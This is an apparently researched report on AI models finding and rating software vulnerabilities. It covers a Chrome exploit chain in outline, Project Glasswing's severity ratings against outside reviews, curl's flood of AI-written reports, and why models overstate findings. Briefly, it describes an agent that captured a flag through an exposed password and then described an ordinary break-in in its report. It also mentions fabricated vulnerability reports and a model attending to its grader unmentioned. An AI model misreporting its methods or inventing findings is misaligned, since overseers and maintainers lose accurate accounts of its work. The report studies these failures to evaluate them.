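The Chrome attack needed four flaws. The first let the attacker corrupt memory in V8, and the second let the attacker break out of V8's sandbox and take over the part of the browser that displays the page. The third, a timing flaw in a storage feature, let the attacker read memory and learn the layout of the more privileged main process. The fourth, a memory error in Chrome's sign-in feature, let the attacker run code outside the browser's sandbox.

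Someone assessing the storage flaw alone might well have called it a dead end, because it only reads memory and an attacker must already control part of the browser to use it. That would have been correct for an attacker with no other bugs, but this model had many, and in the chain the storage flaw supplied information that the last step needed. Anthropic says it reported 62 Chrome flaws rated high or critical, including 13 sandbox escapes.

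The Hacker News describes the Safari, Android and Windows attacks as ending in stolen data or a crashed server, not code execution, so ExploitGym would have scored all three as failures. The Windows attack only crashes its target, but that is already serious harm to a company that depends on the server.

Anthropic describes "initial prompting" and "little human involvement", but The Hacker News points out that it does not break down what people did at each step. The successes therefore don't show whether the model itself identified which unpromising leads to keep or a person sometimes told it to carry on.

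### What to write down when no exploit turns up

In *Don't ask the model if the agent did its job*, Strike, a company that sells security testing by AI agents, describes the customer's problem when an agent returns an empty report: "how do you know there was genuinely nothing there?" Strike wants to learn from each run whether it is worth repeating and who has to fix what. Its team first considered asking a language model to diagnose the run from its log, but dropped the idea.

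The agent's own summary is not enough either. In one of Koyalwar's runs, an agent captured the flag using a password someone had left exposed, then described a normal break-in in its final report without mentioning the password. A negative report should be based on the log of what the agent did, starting with how the attempt ended.

| How the attempt ended | Example from ExploitGym | What it says about the bug |
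|---|---|---|
| The agent ran out of time | Mythos Preview on 24% of bugs, GPT-5.5 on 36% | Some evidence of a dead end, depending on the agent's skill |
| The agent judged the bug non-exploitable and stopped | Frequent with Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Depends on whether it tested its reasons |
| The agent got in through another bug | 90 of GPT-5.5's flags | Little, since it had no need to keep working on this bug |
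| The agent refused | GPT-5.4 36 times, GLM-5.1 23 times | Nothing |

An agent may have a very good reason to stop early. If it found a length check and tried inputs designed to get past it, all of which failed, its 14 minutes of work could be more informative than two hours of random attempts. But if it only read the code and assumed that the check worked, its conclusion is untested. The report has to make clear which of these happened.

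A useful negative report on the thumbnailer might look like this:

> We tested version 2.3 on 64-bit Linux with address randomisation on. The attacker can use only the public upload form. Two agents, built on models from different companies, made three attempts each with a limit of two hours. Four attempts ran out of time. In the other two, the agent stopped because it could not find out where anything was in memory. Both agents could overwrite the record next to the caption, but neither could read memory. The same procedure exploited 8 of 20 similar bugs that are known to be exploitable. We should reopen this case if anyone finds a way to read the thumbnailer's memory.

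The next investigator can start from the overwritten record, which also shows that the bug already gives an attacker a primitive. Because the final sentence identifies a memory-reading bug as the missing piece, anyone who later finds one in the thumbnailer will know to combine the two.

The 20 similar bugs are used to measure how often the whole procedure succeeds. The full set of six attempts succeeded on 8 of them, so we can treat the procedure as one attempt with a 40% chance of success, without guessing whether the six attempts were independent. If the thumbnailer's bug had a 30% chance of being exploitable beforehand, the failure lowers that chance to about 20%.

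Even 20% may be too low. Bugs with known exploits are probably easier than other exploitable bugs, since someone has already managed to exploit them, and the models may have read about those exploits in training. Both would make the procedure look better than it is. If its real chance of success on a new exploitable bug were 20%, the failure would still leave a probability of about 26% that this bug is exploitable.

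## How AI severity ratings fare under outside review

A model that reports a bug usually also grades its severity from low to critical, and teams without time to review every report start with the critical ones. The best public evidence on these grades comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic started on 7 April 2026. The company gives selected organisations access to its Mythos models so that they can find vulnerabilities in important software before attackers do. It also scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to their maintainers.

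Outsiders can check only the open-source part of the project. *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports at least 129,000 verified flaws across the whole project, but partners such as Microsoft and Cisco can fix flaws in their own products without announcing them (Cornelißen, *Glasswing*, 2026).

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives these counts for 2 November 2026.

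| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates (every distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced) | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by one of six outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as valid by the firm | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after a firm's review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly, without that review | 3,225 |
| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

The firms reproduce each issue, decide whether it is real and grade its severity. They confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed, a figure Anthropic calls the true positive rate. Review is slow, and Anthropic describes itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

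A "true positive" here need not be exploitable. The count includes real bugs that someone had already reported. It also includes bugs that maintainers are unlikely to fix, either because attackers can't normally reach the code or because the bug falls outside the project's threat model (the attacks it commits to defending against). A firm that reproduced the thumbnailer's overflow would confirm it as a true positive even if only administrators could upload photos. Barring mistakes by the firms, 94.2% is therefore an upper limit on the share of reviewed findings that an attacker could exploit. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one.

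The rate also covers only 17% of the candidates. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic sends the highest-severity bugs to reviewers, so the sample is not random. According to Anthropic's May update, quoted by longform.social, Claude had rated 6,202 of the 23,019 candidates (about 27%) high or critical. Such findings made up 1,752 of the 1,900 that the firms had reviewed (92%).

No firm had reviewed the other 31,590 candidates by November, so nobody knows how many are real. If half were, 57% of all candidates would be real.

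The share of reviewed findings that were confirmed has risen since the summer, but this is poor evidence that Claude became more accurate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) lists 5,008 findings reviewed and 4,576 confirmed as of 26 August, leaving 432 unconfirmed. By November the firms had reviewed 1,368 more, yet the number unconfirmed had fallen to 367. Anthropic must have changed some earlier verdicts or removed some findings from the count. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains why three other totals fell in November, but not this drop.

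### Echo's comparison of 27 findings

Echo, a software supply chain company, compared Claude's severity ratings with other people's ratings of the same bugs. By 22 May, 88 of Anthropic's findings had become published security advisories, 27 of them with CVE numbers. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports how Mythos Preview, maintainers and independent CVSS scorers rated those 27.

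| Rating | Mythos Preview | Maintainers and independent scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | 8 | 1 |
| High | 15 | 16 |
| Medium | 4 | 8 |
| Low | 0 | 2 |

Mythos Preview and the outside reviewers gave different severity ratings to 14 of the 27 bugs. Mythos Preview rated 13 of those higher than the reviewers did, and the reviewers gave the higher rating to the other, a flaw in jq, a tool for processing data files. The reviewers agreed with only one of Mythos Preview's eight critical ratings.

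One of the other seven concerned Temporal Server, which runs long, multi-step jobs called workflows. Several teams or customers can share one installation, each keeping its workflows in a separate namespace. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-5199 Detail*, the code that handles workflows in batches checked the ID of the namespace it was working on but accepted a namespace name that the attacker could control. It then used the server's privileged credentials to act on the namespace with that name, so one customer could delete another's workflows.

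Mythos Preview rated this critical, while Temporal scored it 2.3 out of 10, which is low. Several conditions have to hold before the attack works:

1. The attacker needs an account that can make changes in some namespace on the same cluster, the group of machines running the installation.
2. The attacker must know or guess the IDs of particular workflows in the victim's namespace.
3. The operator must have set up the server so that its internal components have authority across namespaces.

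Even then, the attacker can only signal, reset or delete those workflows. Temporal scored the bug as causing no loss of confidential data and only limited damage to the workflows.

Someone reading the source code can see the missing check, but not how a particular operator has configured the server, whether strangers can get accounts or how easy the IDs are to guess. Temporal knows far more about these things, but it was grading its own product, and the flaw affected its cloud service, where customers share infrastructure. NVD has not published its own score. A customer whose jobs a stranger could delete might reasonably consider Temporal's 2.3 too low, but the conditions for an attack make "critical" hard to defend.

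The second case is a flaw in MinIO, which can store files across several servers. These servers send one another requests to read data, and one type of request could name a file outside the storage folders. According to Vulners, Claude rated the flaw critical, an outside firm rated it high and MinIO settled on medium. GitLab's *CVE-2026-42600* (2026) explains that the attacker must hold a token signed with the cluster's root password. The flaw affects only installations with more than one server, and lets an attacker read files but not change them.

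Anyone with the root password already controls everything stored in MinIO. The flaw also gives them access to any other files on the machine that the MinIO process can read. That matters if the person running MinIO isn't supposed to have access to the rest of the machine, but it is a small gain over what they already control.

Help Net Security treats both downgrades as examples of the model lacking access to information, which fits Temporal better than MinIO. MinIO's code checks the token and determines whether this type of request is accepted at all, so Claude could have discovered both conditions by reading further. The code doesn't show how carefully operators guard the root password or whether MinIO trusts everyone who has it. Claude's MinIO rating was probably wrong partly because Claude lacked information and partly because it gave too little weight to information it had.

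Anthropic withdrew its MinIO report on 19 August. The flaw could still have been real, because Anthropic also withdraws reports that duplicate a known issue or whose details it has edited. According to NVD, MinIO had fixed the flaw in a release dated 14 April.

### Why the outside firms agreed more often

Echo's results look very different from those Anthropic published when it launched Mythos Preview. Carlini and colleagues reported that expert contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. In 98%, their rating was within one level of the model's. If this held for the remaining findings, they wrote, Anthropic would have found over a thousand more critical vulnerabilities and thousands more high-severity ones. Tom's Hardware criticised the company for basing such large claims on 198 reviews.

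The dashboard now has a similar comparison for 1,868 findings.

| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low | Share unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 | 56% |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 | 96% |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 | 91% |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 | 79% |

Overall, 88% of Claude's ratings match the firms' exactly and 98% are within one level, almost the same as at launch. The 98% means very little, because the firms rated 1,222 of these findings high, and rating every finding high without reading it would be within one level 97% of the time. That approach would match the firms exactly only 65% of the time, so Claude's 88% does reflect some skill.

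Claude's critical ratings were the least reliable, and the firms lowered 132 of the 302. Across all levels, Claude rated the finding too high in 169 of the 225 disagreements. Its ratings would still help a team decide where to start, because the 302 findings it called critical are 16% of the total but include 170 of the 189 that the firms called critical. Claude rated five of the other 19 medium or low. Those mistakes are more dangerous than overrating, since a busy team might not look at those findings for months.

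The larger share of critical ratings in Echo's sample explains only a little of the difference. At the firms' rates of agreement, about 22 or 23 of Echo's 27 ratings would match, but Echo found that 13 did. Chance is not a convincing explanation either. If 56% of critical ratings normally held up, the probability that at most one in a sample of eight would do so is only about 1.5%.

A more likely reason is that the raters had different information. Maintainers know how people run their software and which attacks they have promised to prevent. Anthropic says many projects have their own severity rules, which Claude can't see when it assigns a rating, and that the outside firms tend to give lower ratings than Claude because they consider this context. The MinIO flaw fits this pattern. Its rating fell from critical to high when a firm reviewed it, and to medium when the maintainers did.

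The firms may also have been influenced by Claude's rating. Anthropic hired them, and Claude's rating goes on the report before any outside review. The dashboard doesn't make clear whether the firms see it before choosing their own. If they do, a reviewer who is unsure between high and critical may keep Claude's "critical" rating. Maintainers can be biased toward lower ratings, because a critical flaw is embarrassing and obliges them to act quickly.

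Maintainers' ratings from later in the year also suggest that Claude rates too high. In September, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared the findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated. Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, and the maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers usually give a rating by publishing an advisory, so the comparison probably omits most of the reports they rejected or ignored, and including those might make Claude look worse.

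In May, the firms agreed with Claude's severity ratings much less than the launch figures would suggest. Of the 1,752 findings Claude had rated high or critical, they confirmed 1,587 as real but only 1,094 (69% of the real ones) as high or critical. Echo's counts imply that maintainers kept almost the same share of such ratings at high or critical, 16 of 23, though that sample is small.

The share is much higher in the November table, at 96%, possibly because of which findings the table includes. It covers only those in Anthropic's disclosure ledger, a public list of findings the company has reported or plans to report, and Anthropic reports critical and high ones first. When a firm lowers a finding from high to medium, Anthropic has less reason to report it soon, so the finding may never reach the table. That would leave many disagreements out of the count. Findings that firms rejected as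 false are probably missing too, whatever severity Claude gave them.

Claude's ratings may also have improved, since the November figures include newer models. A table of every finding the firms have reviewed, including the rejected ones, would help settle this.

Garrity complains in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* that Anthropic publishes Claude's ratings without the CVSS answers behind them, if there are any. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Claude's errors come from overestimating the damage, overlooking the privileges an attacker needs or using a different scale from the maintainers. Claude may assume the worst about anything the code leaves open, as NVD's analysts do when a vendor withholds details. That would explain why most of its errors are overestimates.

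### VulnCheck's criticism of Project Glasswing

Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, and has followed Project Glasswing since it began. His review of 9 November, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (VulnCheck, 2026), is the harshest so far. Anthropic had not responded to a request for comment when Infosecurity Magazine covered the review two days later (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

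VulnCheck's main complaint, that only 217 of the 37,966 findings have been fixed and only 15 of those since early September, makes the programme look worse than it is. Cornelißen checked the figures against the dashboard and found that 217 is the number of ledger entries marked "fixed", while Anthropic counts 629 findings for which maintainers have released a patch. The 37,966 findings also include ones that maintainers haven't received. Maintainers have patched 629 of the 5,087 findings reported to them, or 12%. That share is still small, but it can't be used to tell how many of the rest are unimportant and how many are waiting for someone with time to fix them.

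VulnCheck also questions the 94.2% true positive rate, because Anthropic has marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn another 419. VulnCheck takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the bugs while Anthropic had not yet reported them. But Anthropic's glossary defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. A duplicate can still be a real bug, so the duplicates don't undermine the true positive rate. However, Anthropic counted many bugs more than once, since duplicates make up 23% of the ledger.

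The 419 withdrawn findings are more relevant to accuracy, but it is unclear how many were wrong, because Anthropic withdraws findings for several reasons. Some duplicated issues that others already knew about.

Anthropic sent 3,225 of its reports to maintainers without a review by an outside firm, and it warns on its dashboard that these may contain false positives. Poireault subtracts the duplicates and withdrawals from the ledger and describes the remaining 5,276 entries as "validated as real unique vulnerabilities", which gives Anthropic too much credit.

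VulnCheck has also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic and knows of attacks using only two. One, listed as critical on the dashboard, is a flaw in the publishing platform Ghost that lets outsiders read its database. Garrity considers the low number a reason to doubt that Anthropic's findings are as dangerous as it claimed. But the low number is weak evidence about exploitability, because attackers may have easier ways in and some attacks go unnoticed.

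Cornelißen's better evidence comes from maintainers. The developers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, concluded that 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic did not describe vulnerabilities. He says Anthropic has acknowledged that some maintainers consider its severity ratings inflated.

AI severity ratings may soon matter more. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for high and critical vulnerabilities in January 2027, compared with the 90 days its policy has generally allowed at most. If Claude's own rating sets the deadline for reports that no firm has reviewed, a maintainer could have a month to fix a bug that should have been rated medium, while more serious bugs wait.

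## What reaches the people who maintain software

The curl project is the best-documented example of what AI tools send to maintainers, because it publishes the reports it rejects as well as those it accepts, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, writes about them almost every week. Phones, cars, televisions and game consoles all contain copies of curl, perhaps thirty billion in total. Its developers decided that more than half of Anthropic's 34 reports did not describe vulnerabilities, and they have received hundreds of other AI-assisted reports this year.

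### Invented reports and the end of the bounty

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's code for the web protocol HTTP/3. The report included a proof of concept and output from a debugger, a tool that pauses a running program so that a developer can inspect its memory. *Open source security in spite of AI* (Brockmeier, 2026) recounts that the report looked credible, but the supposedly vulnerable function did not exist in curl and the debugger session was fake. Stenberg says he wasted far too much time on it. In his October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), he shows a report of this kind and lists what was false in it, including the crash and the processor's register values.

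Such reports had been arriving since 2023. Well-written nonsense takes longer to reject than obvious nonsense, as Stenberg explains in *The I in LLM stands for intelligence*. By November 2025 he had collected 36 examples under his GitHub name, bagder, in *AI slop security reports submitted to curl*. ("Slop" is a common term for worthless machine-written text.)

Stenberg (2025) reports in *Death by a thousand slops* that about 20% of the reports to curl in the first half of 2025 were AI slop and only about 5% described real vulnerabilities. The team suspected that AI had written many of the rest too but couldn't be sure. In earlier years, about one report in six had been real. By February 2026, Stenberg put the figure at one in 20 or 30, according to Brockmeier.

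Money was part of the attraction. Since 2019 curl had run a bug bounty that paid $500 for a low-severity vulnerability and up to $10,000 for a critical one. Stenberg tried asking bug reporters whether they had used AI, banning them and shaming them in public. People soon stopped admitting to AI use, and anyone he banned could open a new account. The bounty ended on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*. The project blamed "too strong incentives to find and make up 'problems' in bad faith" in a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*.

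AI tools were already useful to curl when people used them more carefully. In May 2025 Stenberg complained, in a post that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced, that he had yet to see a valid report made with AI help. Five months later his team finished checking 809 possible issues from two AI security companies, ZeroPath and Aisle. Stenberg (2025) wrote in his weekly email of 17 October that about 15% were real problems, so the team fixed roughly 120 bugs and discarded nearly 700 false leads.

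### Real bugs reported as vulnerabilities

The reports changed in March 2026. Stenberg (2026) wrote in April, in *High-Quality Chaos*, that slop was no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports now described real vulnerabilities, about the same share as before AI. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Some slop remains, since his email of 14 August 2026 mentions a reporter whom an AI had "grossly misled".

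The bounty ended around the time the models improved, so curl's figures alone can't separate the two causes. Better models probably mattered more, because the Linux kernel's security list changed in the same way. Willy Tarreau, quoted by Willison (2026), recalls that reports to the list rose to about ten a week over the previous year and that the increase was all slop. From January 2026 the list received five to ten a day, and most were correct.

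A report can be correct about the code and still wrong about security. Stenberg describes AI-written reports that combine curl's options in ways no real application is likely to use. Other reports describe a fault that occurs every time, so any developer who wrote such a program would notice it at once. He also rejects reports about behaviour that curl's documentation warns of, because the project never promised anything else. In one week in April, the curl project received seven reports and confirmed one vulnerability. Most of the others concerned plain bugs or unclear documentation, according to his email of 11 April 2026.

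People also struggle to tell vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs. A week later, Stenberg confirmed a vulnerability, then decided it was "just a bug" (email of 18 April 2026).

### The Mythos scan and what came after it

Anthropic offered open-source projects access to Mythos Preview through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg accepted but never received it, so someone else scanned curl's 178,000 lines of code and sent him the report in May. Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, says the report listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, his team agreed that one was a vulnerability and rated it low severity. Of the other four, three described limitations that curl's documentation already mentions, and one was a bug but not a vulnerability.

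The model had confirmed its findings by rereading the source code. The scan covered the two directories that hold curl's program code, so the model may never have seen the documentation that settled three of the five cases. The report also described about twenty bugs that the model did not consider vulnerabilities, and hardly any of those were false.

Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he added that he could judge it only on curl. Other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl, which left fewer easy bugs to find. Five findings are also too few to estimate an error rate.

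The scan was a poor guide to how many vulnerabilities remained. curl's October release fixed 22 more (Stenberg, 2026). The worst let a malicious server run code on a computer that was uploading data to it. Luna Tong of Anthropic found it in September with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that checks open-source projects. Stenberg rated it high, a grade curl had given only two other vulnerabilities since 2021. He did not rate it critical because an attack needs many conditions to line up and would most likely just crash the program. The Mythos report listed HTTP/2, the protocol involved, among the code it covered and found no memory-safety vulnerabilities in any of it, so the scan missed this flaw if it was already there in May.

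curl then enrolled in OSS Scanner, and on 5 November Anthropic sent it 45 claimed vulnerabilities at once. Stenberg, in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, gives the team's initial verdicts:

| Verdict | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, low severity | 5 | 11% |
| Plain bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

Following the advice in the last of these would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about. But 41 of the 45 findings identified a real defect, so the scanner was good at finding bugs but far too often labeled them vulnerabilities. It rated 44 findings low severity and one medium. A June review of curl had a similar result. An engineer from the security firm Trail of Bits, in some form of cooperation with OpenAI, listed 22 issues, and the curl project had confirmed one as a vulnerability by the time of Stenberg's email of 12 June 2026.

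Plain bugs made up about 43% of reports to curl earlier in 2026, roughly half the share in Anthropic's batch. Some of the difference exists because curl's maintainers have raised their standard for what counts as a low-severity vulnerability. This is understandable, since every confirmed vulnerability requires an advisory and makes work for everyone who uses curl. Stenberg says he wants to turn down more reports of flaws that hurt no users.

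Some of the 36 plain bugs could therefore be exploitable bugs misjudged as dead ends. A new feature could also make others exploitable later, as a HAProxy developer notes in a comment on Stenberg's April post. Nobody has re-examined the 36 the way Zou and colleagues re-examined the kernel's supposedly low-risk bugs. A wrong verdict does less damage at curl than at many other projects because the team fixes plain bugs too. It can still leave people on older versions exposed, since a fix without an advisory gives them little reason to update, as happened with Ivanti.

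### Invented entries in the national database

False reports can also get past the people who know the software. The security company JFrog examined 55 vulnerability records from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. They had still entered the US National Vulnerability Database, as Constantin (2026) reports in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*. Six described critical flaws in SQLite, a database engine built into a huge number of programs, and one of the 55 records had the maximum severity score of 10.

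An invented report to curl wastes the time of a few maintainers, who can check it against their own code, but an invented database record can reach every company whose scanner relies on the database. Each company may then have to investigate a nonexistent flaw in SQLite, usually without knowing SQLite well. Constantin thinks AI agents that fix bugs are the most likely to be fooled. An agent told to repair an imaginary flaw could change code that works.

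JFrog's figure covers one bad source, so it doesn't measure what share of the whole database is false. But it shows that a CVE number and a high score don't prove anyone has reproduced a flaw.

### The cost of checking

Stenberg estimated in 2025 that each report occupied three or four people for half an hour to three hours each, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. With 5% of reports genuine, the team had to check 20 reports to find one vulnerability, which took 30 to 240 hours. At 15%, finding one would take 10 to 80 hours with the same effort per report.

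But the effort per report has probably grown. In his October talk, Stenberg puts the time at "hours to days per issue" and says better reports take longer to assess. They are also very long. One from December 2025 ran to 736 lines, according to that week's email. By May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the rate of 2024. Some members of its security team have only about three hours a week for the project.

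The talk also quotes an example from Contrast Security, a company that sells security tools. An AI scan of a business application with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them would take one engineer about 45 working weeks and cost $128,000, about 400 times the price of the scan. That estimate assumes half an hour per finding, which is less than curl's maintainers tend to spend on a report.

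Real vulnerabilities go unaddressed while maintainers work through all these reports. curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for all of July so that its maintainers could rest. Stenberg knew of no harm from the break but said it was too early to tell. He suspended assessments again before the September release, although he knew that the long queue contained real vulnerabilities (email of 5 September 2026).

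Apple limited how many reports one researcher can have open at a time, after a wave of convincing reports about invented or purely theoretical flaws. *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw* (Leong, 2026) describes how this limit blocked a report from Bynario, an Italian security startup that says it used GPT-5.5 to find more than 50 possible vulnerabilities in macOS within three weeks. The blocked report was about one that could give an attacker full control of a Mac and might have sold for $100,000 to $200,000 on the black market. This is mainly Bynario's account, but such a limit has a clear weakness because it ignores how serious each report is.

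A convincing demonstration can get a serious report handled sooner. Tong's report on the high-severity curl flaw included everything needed to reproduce the attack, and the team confirmed it within hours. GitHub now asks for a working proof of concept too, according to CyberScoop's *AI might cut false positives, but it won’t stop the slop*. Asking for one should stop most invented reports, but it won't stop reports that present plain bugs as vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 45 findings came with inputs that reproduced them, but 36 were plain bugs.

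Since 26 October, curl has asked people to submit low and medium-severity reports in public, so that outsiders can help assess them. Attackers can also read these reports, but Stenberg accepts this because the flaws are minor. He thinks a serious flaw is unlikely to be reported publicly by mistake, since reporters almost never understate a problem.

### Exploited and exploitable

Clubic reports in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that organisations had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. It cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers exploit about 1.4% of them.

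The other 98.6% are not necessarily dead ends, because a vulnerability counts as exploited only once someone notices attackers using it. The high-severity curl flaw, for example, is exploitable even if nobody ever attacks it. Attackers may not have used the most recent flaws yet, and records of invented flaws also lower the percentage because nobody can exploit them.

VulnCheck's figure is useful for deciding what to fix first, but using it as the base rate for whether a bug can be exploited would be a mistake. It also doesn't show that the extra vulnerabilities of 2026 are harmless. The percentage has stayed about the same while the total has more than doubled, so the number attackers exploit must have roughly doubled too.

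### Valsorda's case that judgement is the bottleneck

Filippo Valsorda, who used to lead the security team for Google's programming language Go, is more impressed by the models. In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* (2026), he argues that they are as good as almost any security researcher and that anyone can run them. Maintainers used to owe outside reporters a prompt answer, because reporters offered rare knowledge and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers can get the same findings from a model, and so can attackers. The scarce skill is telling which findings are real, and he thinks outside reporters can't help much with that unless the maintainers already trust them.

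curl's figures support much of this. The share of real vulnerabilities among its reports in spring 2026 was close to the one in six of earlier years. People using AI therefore recognised vulnerabilities about as reliably as reporters did before, while sending several times as many reports. Stenberg himself remarks that human reporters are also bad at separating bugs from vulnerabilities and at judging severity.

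Stenberg and Valsorda differ more over what maintainers owe reporters. Stenberg thinks ignoring a true report would betray curl's users, however tiresome the report is. Valsorda at first thought curl's July break went too far, but by the time he wrote his essay he could no longer find an argument that answering reports is the best way to protect users.

Valsorda argues from experience and gives no counts, so his essay is not evidence of how often models judge a bug correctly. Stenberg does give counts, but they come only from curl, an old and unusually well-tested program, and his reporters rarely reveal which model they used. In a poll he calls unscientific, more than two dozen other projects told him they see the same trend. The maintainers of Tekton, a system for building and releasing software, say in their talk description for Open Source Summit Europe (2026) that they received more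 security reports in four months of 2026 than in all previous years combined, and that many were valid. The poll and the Tekton account show that the surge in reports extends well beyond curl, but neither gives the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities.

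## Why models overstate results and how truthfully they report failure

People confuse bugs with vulnerabilities too, so some mistakes in AI reports reflect how hard it is to tell the two apart. Researchers and security companies also blame language models' overstated claims on pattern matching, leading questions, training that rewards guessing over admitting ignorance, and missing information about how people run the software.

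### Code that resembles a known flaw

A model learns from large numbers of vulnerability reports, exploit write-ups and source files. When it reads code that looks like a known flaw, a report of that flaw is the most plausible thing to write next. XBOW's *Why LLMs Hallucinate Vulnerabilities* gives this explanation. The results of AWS's benchmark fit it, since most of the models flagged at least three quarters of the safe code that AWS had made to look dangerous.

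XBOW's own example is less convincing. Its agent was testing Z-Push, a program that synchronises email and calendars with phones, and suspected SQL injection because the server's responses resembled those in known cases. XBOW's separate checks confirmed the suspicion. The example shows why suspicions need checking, but it isn't evidence that pattern matching causes false alarms, because this suspicion was correct.

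XBOW, which sells this kind of checking, also claims that smarter models cannot solve the problem. That is true when the answer depends on facts that the code doesn't contain, but on AWS's benchmark Opus 5 raised far fewer false alarms than Opus 4.8 without running anything. Pattern matching can't explain why the same models flagged safe code far less often when AWS asked them to argue that an attack would work, because the suspicious patterns were still there.

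### Questions that assume a bug

The prompt "Find the vulnerability in this code" implies that there is one. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Mythos 5, its published report on the model's tests, describes an experiment on false assumptions of this kind. Anthropic asked models about things that don't exist, first directly and then in a way that took them for granted. For the thumbnailer, the two questions might be "Does the caption code have an overflow?" and "How would an attacker use the overflow in the caption code?" A model passed only if it rejected the assumption both times. Opus 4.8 did best and Mythos 5 came second.

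Anthropic also gave models science and mathematics problems along with a wrong answer from the user, who sometimes pressed the model to accept it. On these problems, Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview did about equally well, and both did better than Opus 4.8. A model that resists one kind of false assumption may therefore be worse at resisting another. Neither experiment involved bugs.

Leading questions can't be the main cause of the false positives in AWS's test, because the direct prompt there asks whether the code is vulnerable. A false statement can also cause the opposite mistake. Opus 4.6, for example, believed a Checkmarx tester who falsely said that a working attack had failed. A better way to test whether leading questions cause false positives would be to give models the same safe code with a neutral question and a leading one, then compare the false positive rates.

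### Scoring that rewards guesses

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares language models to students who guess on an exam because a blank answer earns no points. Three of the four researchers work at OpenAI.

The researchers' explanation begins with pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a huge collection of text. Some facts, such as strangers' birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers predict mathematically that the model will invent at least 20% of birthdays, even if the text contains no errors. Later training could teach it to answer "I don't know" instead, but most tests give no credit for that.

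Suppose a test asks models to grade the severity of 100 bugs on a scale with four levels. Two models can grade 60 of them correctly but can do no better than chance on the other 40. One answers "I don't know" for those 40, while the other guesses and gets a quarter of them right. The table shows their scores if a correct answer earns one point and "I don't know" earns none.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model that admits ignorance | Model that guesses |
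|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 70 |
| 1 | 60 | 40 |
| 3 | 60 | −20 |
| 9 | 60 | −200 |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, guessing scores better on average than not answering whenever there is any chance of being right. With a penalty of *k* points, an answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average. That is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), so answering is worthwhile above 50% confidence with a penalty of 1, above 75% with a penalty of 3 and above 90% with a penalty of 9. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to adopt such penalties and state them in the instructions, so that the confidence needed to answer is explicit.

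In a review of ten widely used benchmarks, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit but may still rank an honest admission below a decent answer that contains made-up details. People who rate answers during training can also discourage models from admitting uncertainty. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and models trained on their ratings pick up the preference.

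This account shows what a test-taker should do to score well, but it doesn't measure how much such tests have changed any real model. Anthropic has some more direct evidence. It examined the internal activity of a version of Mythos 5 during training on coding tasks and found signs that the model often took its grader into account without mentioning it. These signs became more common as training continued. When the researchers suppressed this grader-related activity, the model less often flagged minor choices as judgement calls or announced that it had followed instructions. Grading therefore seems to affect how a model presents its work, though Anthropic calls the effects mostly superficial, and they concern style more than false claims.

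Developers can also make a model more willing to abstain. Anthropic scores some of its factual tests by subtracting wrong answers from right ones, a penalty of 1 per wrong answer. Opus 4.8 improved on earlier models mainly by abstaining when unsure, while Mythos 5 improved by knowing more. According to its system card, Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones.

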